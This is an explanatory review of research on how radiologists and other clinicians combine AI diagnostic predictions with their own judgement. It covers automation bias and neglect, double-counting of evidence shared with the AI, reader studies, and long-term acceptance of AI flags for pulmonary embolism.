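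The AI looks worst when the standard comes from other participants, with higher accuracy than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, instead of 78%. Under such a standard, radiologists score higher for habits they share and lower for following the AI away from the usual opinion, even if the AI is right.

The results depend less on the choice of findings. Agarwal (2022) preregistered Design 2 under the title *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, with averages over all findings and over all findings with AI predictions as the main outcomes. History reduced the deviation on those averages by about 2% to 3%, a slightly smaller and less certain effect than for the two broad findings. AI again made no significant difference.

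### An older AI and a remote setting

CheXpert dates from 2019, so a newer system might have helped more. CheXpert's performance also varied by finding. Measured by AUC, it outperformed 89% of the radiologists on atelectasis but only 43% on pneumothorax.

More accurate AI predictions would probably have helped. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same experiment across fifteen findings. They measured error as the distance from the panel's average probability on a 100-point scale. When the AI was within 20 points of the panel, seeing its prediction reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. In the very rare cases when the AI was off by more than 80 points, radiologists' error rose by 17 points.

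The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Overall, predictions that were too low did less harm than predictions that were too high by the same amount, and moderately low ones even helped on average. Yu and colleagues warn against explaining this difference psychologically, because the AI's errors are not spread evenly across patients.

A more accurate AI would not necessarily solve the main problem. CheXpert was already more accurate than most of the radiologists by the panel's standard, yet they did not benefit from it on average. With a better system, assisted radiologists might improve but still fall further behind the AI alone.

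Newer reader studies do not show what would happen with a current image-reading system. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models, including GPT-5. But GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, so the radiologists had already done much of the visual work.

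A comparison by Agarwal and colleagues gives no sign that the participants tried less hard because no patient was waiting. The participants disagreed with the panel in 19.4% of cases, the same rate as the Stanford radiologists who originally diagnosed the same patients. The comparison is rough because software had to convert the Stanford radiologists' written reports into yes-or-no answers. Many of the participants also read scans remotely for a living.

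The experiment is less realistic in other ways. Participants both interpreted the film and recommended treatment, which one doctor does not usually do. They also had little time to learn when to trust the AI. Its effect on accuracy did not change measurably over Design 2, which had only four sessions. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) studied a hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists there rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first and 12% by the second year.

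### Which radiologists benefit

Agarwal and colleagues report that about 48% of the radiologists did better with AI on the two broad findings. To give the AI only to these radiologists, a hospital would need to identify them in advance. Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit, either separately or together. When they used all three to divide radiologists into those predicted to gain more and those predicted to gain less, the two groups' average gains were almost the same (0.07 and 0.09 points).

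A simple comparison of radiologists' accuracy with and without AI exaggerates how much AI helps the weaker ones. Suppose a radiologist has an unlucky day and misreads several films without AI. Their measured skill is then too low, and they will probably do better on the next set even without help, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. If they use AI for that set, the AI will seem to have caused the improvement.

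To avoid a spurious link between skill and benefit, Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the gain from AI on another. Skill measured this way did not significantly predict who benefited. When both were measured on the same patients, the spurious link was strong, and each extra point of unaided error seemed to add about a third of a point to the gain. Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

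Using data from all 227 radiologists, Martin (2026) found in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that how well radiologists judge their own accuracy is a more promising predictor. Martin defined confidence as the probability a radiologist gives to the more likely answer, so estimates of 80% and 20% both count as 80% confidence. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 88% has a gap of two percentage points, and a smaller gap means better calibration.

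Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 percentage points in accuracy from AI. Lower unaided accuracy also predicted a larger gain, with an extra 0.69 points for each standard deviation among equally well-calibrated radiologists. These differences are large compared with the average gain in Martin's analysis, which was 0.52 points (from 90.1% to 90.6% over fifteen findings).

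A radiologist who knows when their own opinion is unreliable can defer to the AI in those cases and ignore it in the others, which plausibly explains the link. However, calibration alone was not a useful predictor (p = 0.96). More accurate radiologists tended to be better calibrated but had less room to improve, so the two effects cancelled out. A hospital would therefore have to measure both accuracy and calibration.

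The finding also needs replication. Martin did not register the analysis in advance and is a co-author of the earlier study that it extends. The link with calibration was not statistically significant in Design 1 alone, in Design 2 alone, when radiologists had the clinical history, or when calibration was measured in a more standard way. Agarwal and colleagues cite the analysis as evidence that better-calibrated beliefs predict larger gains, but the link is too fragile to use for choosing which radiologists should get AI. Testing each radiologist with and without the system on patients like those the hospital treats, as Yu and colleagues suggest, is safer but takes more work.

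### Studies where AI helped

Other reader studies have found clearer benefits. Yun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage*, had nine doctors look for bleeding in and around the brain on CT scans from 296 patients. In Singapore, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, had 17 radiologists read mammograms from 500 women. In both studies the readers interpreted every case with and without AI:

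| Task | Readers | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding on brain CT | Doctors outside radiology | 91.9% | 95.0% |
| Bleeding on brain CT | General radiologists | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Bleeding on brain CT | Neuroradiologists | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | Junior residents | 75.8% | 78.9% |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | Senior residents | 76.1% | 80.4% |
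| Breast cancer on mammograms | Consultants | 82.3% | 83.9% |

The gains for neuroradiologists and consultants, the most expert groups, were not statistically significant. Yu and colleagues compared qualified radiologists with one another, while these studies also included trainees and doctors from outside radiology, so the results don't contradict each other. These studies also grouped participants by training rather than by performance in the experiment, so regression to the mean can't explain why the less expert groups gained more.

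The brain CT study is an example of complementary performance, because general radiologists using the AI were more accurate than either the radiologists or the AI alone. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that the AI alone was right in 95.6% of cases, and the radiologists alone were slightly less accurate. Doctors outside radiology improved a great deal with the AI's help, but only to about the AI's level.

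In that study, the AI corrected some of the readers' errors and caused others. Six of the nine readers missed a small bleed on one scan when they read it unaided. The AI gave only a 46.3% probability of a bleed but pointed to the right place, and all six then corrected their answer. On another scan, the AI mistook an artefact near the skull for blood. Three readers had made the same mistake without help, and three more made it after seeing the AI's result.

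The mammography results are more mixed. With AI, senior residents' sensitivity rose from 55.4% to 64.1% with no loss of specificity. Their AUC rose only from 0.85 to 0.88, which could be due to chance, and the AI alone did better, at 0.93. Every reader read the mammograms without AI first and with it a month or more later, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

### Why the results differ

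A stronger AI is one likely reason for the better results. The brain CT system had an AUC of 0.987, compared with CheXpert's 0.85, so it would have misled readers less often. Both successful systems also showed readers where to look. A mark on the scan can prompt a radiologist who has overlooked a small bleed to recheck the right spot, which a probability alone can't do.

The tasks were also simpler, because readers in these two studies looked for one condition, while readers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment assessed a long list of findings, some of which even experts found hard to judge. The Singapore study also had a firmer standard for the correct diagnosis, since biopsies confirmed the cancers and women without a biopsy were followed for two years.

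The successes may also look better than they would be in practice because about half of the patients in both studies had the disease, compared with about 15% for a typical broad finding in the chest X-ray experiment. Suppose an AI system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its positive results are right 90% of the time if half of the patients are sick, but only 61% of the time if 15% are sick, and a reader who trusts every positive result will then raise many more false alarms. In breast screening, where cancer is far rarer, most positive results from such a system would be wrong.

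Across many kinds of task, people assisted by AI tend to do better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two, person or AI, performs best alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the earlier of their two meta-analyses. According to MIT Sloan's summary, combinations are promising for tasks where people outperform the AI and for tasks that involve creating content. Reading chest X-rays with CheXpert was neither, at least by the panel's standard, so unsurprisingly the radiologists with AI assistance did not beat the AI alone. It is more unusual that they did not improve on their own unaided readings.

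Other radiology studies have found similar results. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists included the correct diagnosis in their top three for 75.4% of 240 imaging studies without AI and 78.3% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the least experienced readers improved the most. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

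The type of scan seems to matter too. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) found that AI-assisted doctors were less accurate on X-rays than on CT or MRI. Together, the type of scan and the doctors' seniority explained about half of the variation between studies. But this analysis compared assisted doctors' performance, not how much the AI had improved it, and fractures are often easier to see on CT or MRI with or without AI.

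Nobody can yet say how much each of these differences contributes, because the studies differ in several ways at once. A direct test would give the same radiologists the same films and vary the AI's accuracy separately from whether it marks where a finding is.

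## How radiologists weigh AI predictions against their own judgement

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment shifted their assessments towards the AI's predictions but did not become more accurate on average. They could have given the predictions the wrong weight or overlooked that the AI was reading the same film. These mistakes harm diagnosis in different ways, and Agarwal and colleagues use an equation to distinguish them.

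### The updating equation

The equation describes the probability a radiologist reports after seeing an AI prediction, on the log-odds scale:

log-odds with AI = b × log-likelihood ratio of the AI prediction + d × log-odds without AI

The weight on the AI's evidence is b, and the weight on the radiologist's own evidence is d. A radiologist who followed Bayes' rule would have b = d = 1, and would use the likelihood ratio that holds among films they had already rated the same way. The equation allows for three mistakes:

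- Automation bias: b is larger than d, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too much weight relative to their own.
- Automation neglect: b is smaller than d, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own.
- Signal dependence neglect: the radiologist uses the AI's ordinary likelihood ratio, the one for all patients, as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own.

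A radiologist with b = d = 0.5 shows neither automation bias nor automation neglect, but reports probabilities too close to 50%. Signal dependence neglect is an error in the number that b multiplies, so a radiologist can both underweight the AI and ignore the evidence they share with it.

### How ignoring shared evidence reverses the right answer

Suppose 20% of patients have an opacity. A radiologist looks at one film and puts the chance at 30%, and the AI predicts 40%. If the AI is calibrated, 40% of all patients with this prediction have an opacity. The prediction therefore raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.67, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.67.

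If the radiologist treated the AI as independent evidence and gave it full weight, they would go from 30% to 53%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimate, b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, they go to about 38%:

0.26 × 0.98 + 0.88 × (−0.85) = −0.49

Moving up may be wrong, depending on why the radiologist said 30%. Suppose the hospital checks how often the AI predicts 40% in 1,000 films, and then in the 100 films that this radiologist rates at 30%:

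| Films | AI predicts 40%, opacity present | AI predicts 40%, opacity absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40 of 200 | 60 of 800 | 2.67 |
| The 100 rated at 30% | 6 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 0.67 |

The pale patch that made the radiologist suspicious also raises the AI's prediction. When a film has such a patch and the opacity is real, the AI usually predicts more than 40%, so a prediction of 40% should make the radiologist slightly less suspicious. The correct probability of a real opacity is 6 out of 27, or 22%.

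The radiologist who raised their estimate to 38% moved it in the wrong direction. With a threshold of one third, they would now recommend follow-up, although their own initial estimate and the correctly combined estimate are both below the threshold.

Underweighting alone does not cause this kind of error. If the radiologist used the correct likelihood ratio but gave it a weight of only 0.26, their estimate would fall from 30% to 28%, which is in the right direction but too small a change. With d = 1, an underweighting radiologist's estimate always lies between the unaided probability and the correct one. If it crosses the threshold, the correct probability does too, so any resulting change in their decision is an improvement given the evidence.

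Automation bias can lead a radiologist to the wrong decision. If the evidence justifies raising a probability estimate from 30% to 32% and the radiologist doubles the adjustment, they reach 34% and mistakenly cross any decision threshold between 32% and 34%.

The proof that underweighting AI predictions is harmless requires d, the weight radiologists give their own evidence, to be exactly 1. Agarwal and colleagues consider their estimate of 0.88 close enough, but it leaves some room for harm. A radiologist who starts at 32% would report 34% after a prediction that carried no information, because the lower weight on their own evidence moves their estimate towards 50%.

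### Estimating the weights

Estimating b and d requires the same radiologist to read the same film with and without AI, which happened only in Designs 2 and 3. These two designs supplied 11,420 observations, 7,920 of them from Design 2.

Agarwal and colleagues also had to estimate how much each AI prediction added to a radiologist's own assessment. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the expert panel's verdict from the AI's predictions, the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the radiologist's identity. A radiologist might rate the same film differently on another day, so the team used other radiologists' readings of that film to correct for this variation.

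They then compared three versions of the equation, which differ in how much of the shared evidence the radiologist takes into account. The J-statistic measures how much of each version's error is still predictable from the AI's predictions and other radiologists' readings, so a lower number means a better fit:

| Assumption about the radiologist | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the shared evidence | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
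| Allows for it, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allows for it across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The version in which radiologists ignore the shared evidence fits far better than the other two, which statistical tests reject (p < 0.001). In all three versions, b is smaller than d, so the evidence of automation neglect does not depend on which version is right.

Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this comparison. However, the same version fits best when they include all findings with AI predictions (b = 0.26, d = 1.07), and a different estimation method gives the same weights for the two main findings. The estimates are averages over radiologists whose weights differ.

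The comparison also yields a prediction about where AI should do harm. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist ignored the shared evidence but otherwise gave the AI full weight. The table shows the change in deviation from the panel when radiologists saw the AI prediction, with negative numbers meaning improvement:

| Result of ignoring the shared evidence | Share of readings | Observed | Predicted if radiologists combine correctly | Predicted if they only underweight the AI | Predicted if they make both mistakes |
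|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |

Radiologists got worse in the group where ignoring the shared evidence leads them in the wrong direction, and only the version that includes both mistakes predicts this decline. That version predicts the size of the effects much less well, especially the large improvement in the top row. Some of that improvement may be regression to the mean, since the groups are sorted by the unaided reading.

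### What the estimates assume

No experiment can record everything a radiologist notices on a film, so Agarwal and colleagues use the probabilities the radiologist gave for all the findings as a substitute. This works only if, among patients with the same true diagnosis, those probabilities capture everything the radiologist noticed that is related to the AI's prediction.

A statistical model that includes only a radiologist's ratings could easily misjudge how well they use AI. Suppose a radiologist rates two films at 30%, one because the patch is faint and the other because the film is blurred. If the AI is accurate on faint patches but inaccurate on blurred films, a sensible radiologist would trust its prediction for the first film and discount it for the second. The model has the same 30% rating for both films, so it would count at least one of these responses as a mistake.

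One part of the evidence does not depend on the assumption. If radiologists' probabilities for a group of films are correct, they must average out to the share of those films that have the finding, whatever the radiologists notice. When the AI prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists' average estimate was above that share before they saw the prediction and rose further after they saw it. That increase was a mistake on average, although it could have causes other than signal dependence neglect.

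### Other explanations

When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists lowered their probability estimates and became more accurate, but uncertain predictions raised their estimates. Radiologists might be reluctant to rule out a finding, perhaps because they fear being sued for a missed diagnosis. In the extreme case, they would report whichever probability was higher, their own or the AI's. This would explain the increases but not the decreases.

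Miscalibration in the radiologists' reported probabilities is a more serious problem for the estimates. Radiologists gave the two main findings an average probability of 23%, while the panel found them in about 15% of cases. If a radiologist's initial probability is too high, the correct answer will often be lower for reasons unrelated to the AI. This may explain some of the readings in the "wrong direction" row.

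As a check, Agarwal and colleagues replaced each probability that radiologists reported without AI with the observed frequency of disease among cases given that probability. The model in which radiologists ignore the evidence they share with the AI still fit best, but the weights changed to b = 0.60 for the AI and d = 0.64 for the radiologists' own evidence. Radiologists now seem to give the AI almost as much weight as their own evidence (a ratio of 0.94, up from 0.30). The corrected estimates therefore still support signal dependence neglect, but most of the automation neglect disappears. Radiologists may have seemed to underweight the AI partly because the original estimates took their reported probabilities at face value.

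The deviation score can also make correct updating look harmful. If the evidence justifies raising a probability from 10% to 25%, and 25% of such patients have the finding, the average deviation rises from 0.30 to 0.375. This can't explain the whole pattern, because Agarwal and colleagues calculated the same score for simulated radiologists whose only error was underweighting the AI, and their scores improved at every level of AI prediction.

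Finally, radiologists might reason well but misunderstand the AI, though the experiment gives little sign of this. Few seem to have thought the AI performed poorly. In a survey after the experiment, 16% called it inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Only two of the 104 who commented on the tool seemed confused by it. Radiologists also knew from the instructions that the AI used only the X-ray, which was their main source of evidence too.

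Knowing this is not enough for radiologists to adjust for it. They would also need to know what the AI usually predicts for films that they themselves rate at 30%, and nobody gave them that information. They may also have taken the AI's numbers too literally. In an appendix table, the average AI prediction in Design 1 is about 31%, apparently for the same two findings, which is twice the panel's rate. A radiologist who read a prediction of 40% as a true 40% chance would raise their estimate too often, even if they understood the shared evidence perfectly.

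Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to know whether radiologists reason incorrectly or reason correctly but from false beliefs. The equation describes both equally well, but the remedies differ. Recalibrating the AI's numbers could fix false beliefs about them, whereas a general habit of treating every source as independent would probably need training or a different display.

### Simpler rules that people may follow

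People may not update their beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 American adults to judge whether people in 160 photographs were over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. The updating equation again shows automation neglect, with b = 0.51 and d = 0.78.

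But the equation doesn't capture how revisions varied with people's starting estimates. On the log-odds scale, people who are nearly certain should barely change their probability and people near 50% should change it most, but participants did the opposite. When the AI predicted "over 21", those who had put the chance at 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%, whereas the fitted equation predicts about 10% for someone starting at 2.5%. Those just below 50% went up by only about eight points.

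A simpler rule comes much closer to participants' answers. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if the AI's verdict agrees with their own view, and move it 56% of the way towards 50% if it disagrees. Someone who starts at 2.5% would therefore end at 29% after a disagreement. This rule predicted new answers better than the updating equation did, and so did a rule in which people move part of the way towards a fixed number for each verdict. Both rules also explain why disagreement moved people so much more than agreement. Overall, participants left 79% of their answers unchanged.

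The participants were members of the public responding to a yes-or-no verdict, so the result may not carry over to radiologists who see probabilities. But it raises the possibility that radiologists simply average the AI's estimate with their own. A radiologist doing this with an initial estimate of 10% would raise it after seeing 40% from the AI and lower it after seeing 2%, much as the radiologists did.

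Averaging and signal dependence neglect lead to different predictions when the AI's number lies between the base rate and the radiologist's own estimate. Suppose the base rate is 20%, the radiologist's estimate is 60% and the AI's is 40%. A radiologist who averages the two estimates would lower her own, while one who treats the AI's as independent evidence would raise hers, to about 65% with the estimated weights, because 40% is well above the base rate. Testing only such cases would distinguish the two models better than comparing their overall fit. According to Kovach and colleagues, an earlier version of the radiology paper found that the equation with signal dependence neglect outperformed eleven other models of updating.

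Half of the participants in the photograph experiment learned how accurate the AI was, including how often it was right about people over and under 21. They revised their answers much as the other half did. This suggests that publishing a system's accuracy will not by itself change how people use it.

### Automation bias in other studies

Other experiments seem to show the opposite problem, with clinicians relying too much on AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*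 (2025), clinicians' accuracy on cases where the AI was inaccurate fell from 63% to 53% when they saw its predictions.

Results like these do not prove automation bias as the equation defines it. Even a radiologist who weighed the AI perfectly would do worse on cases chosen because the AI was wrong, but would make up for it on cases where it was right. Measuring b and d requires both kinds of case. Still, a fall from 80% to 20% is hard to reconcile with a weight of 0.26, so the weight probably varies with the task, the reader's experience and how the system presents its answer. For example, a definite rating may be harder to discount than a probability of 40%.

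### When misuse costs more than the AI adds

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a general condition for when AI makes a clinician worse. For squared error and some related measures of loss, it proves that:

realised gain = marginal value of the AI − penalty for misuse

The realised gain is how much the clinician's average loss falls when the clinician has access to the AI. The marginal value is how much it would fall if the clinician used the AI perfectly. The penalty is how far the clinician's answers are from those a perfect user would give. The AI does harm when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

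The paper calculates the penalty for a clinician who knows how precise both sources are but treats them as independent. Let τ_0, τ_H and τ_A be the precision of the prior, the clinician and the AI, and let λ be the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the clinician already has. With T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A, the clinician's average loss with AI is:

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is what the loss would be if the sources really were independent, and the second is the cost of the overlap. The table returns to the earlier example, in which the prior has a precision of 1, the clinician 2 and the AI 1:

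| Overlap | Marginal value | Penalty | Realised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.0541 | 0.0020 | 0.0521 |
| 0.5 | 0.0290 | 0.0082 | 0.0208 |
| 0.75 | 0.0094 | 0.0198 | −0.0104 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0417 | −0.0417 |

More overlap reduces the AI's benefit because the AI adds less new information and the clinician double-counts more. In this example, the AI becomes harmful once the overlap exceeds two thirds.

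Which arrangement works best also depends on how precise the AI is. For the same clinician, with a precision of 2, three levels of overlap give these results:

| Overlap | Clinician alone is best | Clinician with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.4) | Never | AI precision below 3.59 | Above 3.59 |
| Intermediate (0.7) | AI precision below 1.20 | 1.20 to 2.30 | Above 2.30 |
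| High (0.9) | AI precision below 2 | Never | Above 2 |

When the AI's evidence overlaps little with the clinician's, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new. Once the overlap exceeds one half, a weak AI does more harm through double-counting than good through new evidence, so it must improve before it is worth showing to the clinician. Above an overlap of 0.83 for this clinician, showing the AI is never worthwhile, because any AI good enough to help would perform better alone.

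The clinician in this theory gives the AI full weight, unlike the radiologists in the experiment. If she gave it a weight of 0.26 instead, the AI would start to do harm at an overlap of 91% rather than 67%. At an overlap of 75%, the loss of 0.0104 would become a gain of 0.0080. Underweighting the AI partly protects her from double-counting, but it also reduces the gain when the AI's evidence is new. So a hospital that persuaded its radiologists to trust the AI more, without helping them see what it shares with their own reading, could make their diagnoses worse.

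### Does automation eventually win?

*A Bayesian Framework* describes automation as inevitable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. If the AI and the clinician share any information, a sufficiently precise AI alone will outperform a clinician who treats its prediction as independent of her own judgement. She counts the shared evidence twice and pulls the AI's excellent estimate too far towards her own. A clinician who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, so the result depends entirely on this error.

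The paper has no data, but some existing results fit the prediction. When the AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment put the probability of a finding below 20%, it was more accurate alone than the radiologists who saw its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI. In the photograph experiment, the AI was right 76% of the time, but seeing its answer raised participants' accuracy only from 62% to 66%. In the seven clinical case studies described earlier, teams outperformed both the clinicians and the AI only where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI.

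A direct test would follow one group of clinicians on one task as their AI improved, and none of this evidence does that. The clinicians in several of those case studies also failed by rejecting good advice, which is a different kind of misuse from double-counting. In the brain CT study, a highly accurate AI was slightly better than general radiologists working alone, but the radiologists beat it when they had its help. The theory allows for this, because at low and intermediate overlap the AI should work alone only if it is clearly better than the clinician.

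It is also unclear whether people will stop learning, because the four sessions of Design 2 are too few to tell. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham studied became more willing over time to accept the AI's positive results, which is an improvement only if those results are right.

The prediction also assumes that the AI can become precise enough, but in the model its precision can't exceed that of the evidence it has access to. Suppose all the evidence in an image adds up to a precision of 3. The clinician picks up 40% of it, or 1.2, and gets another 0.8 from the clinical history, for a total of 2. With an overlap of 0.4, the AI needs a precision of 3.59 to beat the assisted clinician, but an AI that read the image perfectly would only reach 3. Its average loss would be 0.250, compared with 0.233 for the clinician who uses it, even though the clinician double-counts some of the evidence.

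If the AI could also read the history, its limit would rise to 3.8. The overlap would rise to 0.53, because the clinician already knows everything in the history. The AI would then need a precision of only 2.88 to do better alone.

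## When clinicians accept or override AI advice

Reader studies last days or weeks, but a hospital may use the same AI system for years, and the way radiologists respond to it can change. Goldsmith-Pinkham followed an AI tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, through about five years of routine use in a large hospital system. The data cover 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists. Nearly half of the scans were taken before the AI was introduced, and 53,880 of the rest have AI predictions.

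The AI classifies each scan as showing a clot or not. When it detects a clot, the scan moves to the top of the reading queue and the radiologist sees an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious region. The typical radiologist almost always received the alert after opening the scan, so the system worked more like a second opinion than a way to prioritize scans.

In every 1,000 scans, the AI flagged about 107, and radiologists rejected 17 of those flags. They also diagnosed a clot in 16 of the 893 scans the AI had cleared. On average, each radiologist agreed with 84% of positive results and 97% of negative ones. These percentages differ so much mainly because clots are rare, and most cleared scans would look normal to anyone. Goldsmith-Pinkham takes the gap as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common.

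### Why agreement increased

The fall in rejected flags mentioned earlier, from about 30% in the first year to 12% by the second, varied among radiologists. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of flags to almost none. Radiologists at the 95th percentile for rejections went from 65% to 30%, but were back at about 50% by the fifth year.

Radiologists may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right. They may also have stopped checking them carefully, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham can't distinguish between these explanations and adds a third, that hospitals and the fear of lawsuits encourage radiologists to agree with the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A radiologist who knows this has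 a reason to accept a flag they doubt.

Some of the fall in rejections may not reflect a change in radiologists' attitudes. If the AI had kept flagging 107 scans in 1,000, the overall fall would have added about 19 diagnoses per 1,000 scans. The monthly diagnosis rate shows no clear rise, although it is noisy enough to hide a small one. Hospitals also joined at different times, so the radiologists and scans differed between the first and second years, and the developer improved the interface.

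Patient outcomes also don't show whether greater agreement was safe. The study describes mortality as roughly unchanged, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% of patients before the AI was introduced to 5.1% afterward, more than chance would explain. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency scans, so the increase isn't evidence that the AI did harm.

### What follow-up scans show about overrides

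Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI prediction, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Very few of these had started with a disagreement. The published percentages and test statistics imply the following numbers:

| First scan | Patients scanned again | Both then saw a clot | Only the radiologist did | Only the AI did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist diagnosed a clot, AI did not | 48 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 26 |
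| AI flagged a clot, radiologist rejected it | 26 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 17 |

Doctors treat patients diagnosed with a clot with blood thinners, and a clot can disappear within weeks. Radiologists who diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice may therefore have been right about some of the 26 patients, out of 48 in the first row, who had no visible clot on the second scan. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both seen a clot on the first scan, both saw one again in only 36% of second scans.

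The eight patients in the second row whose clot the radiologist and the AI both recognised on a later scan are more worrying. Some may have had a clot that the radiologist wrongly dismissed, while others may have developed one afterwards. More than nine in ten patients with a disagreement never had a second scan, and doctors presumably ordered one mostly for patients who worried them. The second reading came from another radiologist-AI pair, possibly with the first report at hand, so it was not an independent check.

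Without an independent diagnosis, it is hard to judge accuracy from how often clinicians agree with the AI. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, of which 85 show a real clot. One radiologist rejects only the 15 false flags and diagnoses all 100 scans correctly. Another rejects only 15 of the real clots and diagnoses 70 scans correctly. Both agree with the AI in 85% of cases. A third accepts every flag, so agrees with the AI in all cases, and diagnoses 85 scans correctly.

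Radiologists in the study also seem to have reached the same rate of agreement with the AI in different ways. Those who moved the cursor over the AI's key image in about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of its positive results, as did those who hovered over it in about 45% of alerts. Those who hovered in 26% of alerts agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that the radiologists who hovered least were ignoring the AI and those who hovered most were checking it closely.

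Clinicians are right to reject many of the flags that some AI systems raise. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding in and around the brain, found that the AI alone raised a false alarm in 12.65% of patients without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists. If one patient in ten had a bleed, more than half of the AI's flags would be false. The AI was still useful because it detected all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed. The radiologists detected all 45 that the AI missed.

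### Following biased advice

To measure the harm from bad advice, researchers need cases where they know the advice is bad. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave clinicians predictions from systematically biased AI models, which repeated the same kind of mistake. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see only the predictions.

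Patient Safety Learning's 2023 summary reports that standard AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points above their baseline, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. If those effects held in practice, and explanations made no difference, the AI would lower diagnostic accuracy overall once more than about 28% of the predictions clinicians saw were biased.

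The explanations exposed the AI's bias but did not significantly reduce the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of images that highlighted low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, in patients over 80. The clinicians also had the patients' symptoms, which they could have used to challenge the prediction.

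Perhaps the clinicians did not know how to interpret the highlighting. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to realise that the model may be using age as a shortcut, and then discount the prediction by the right amount. A clinician who expects the AI to be competent might instead assume that the bone matters for a reason they don't understand.

### Ignoring correct advice

Clinicians also lose accuracy when they reject correct advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, gave 125 participants from ten countries 50 head CT scans and some information about each patient, and asked them to look for bleeding. Participants read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with only an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice reduced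 accuracy more than following wrong advice did.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, which had by then been published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the other 75 were trainees or doctors from other fields. The AI's advice was correct in 80% of cases.

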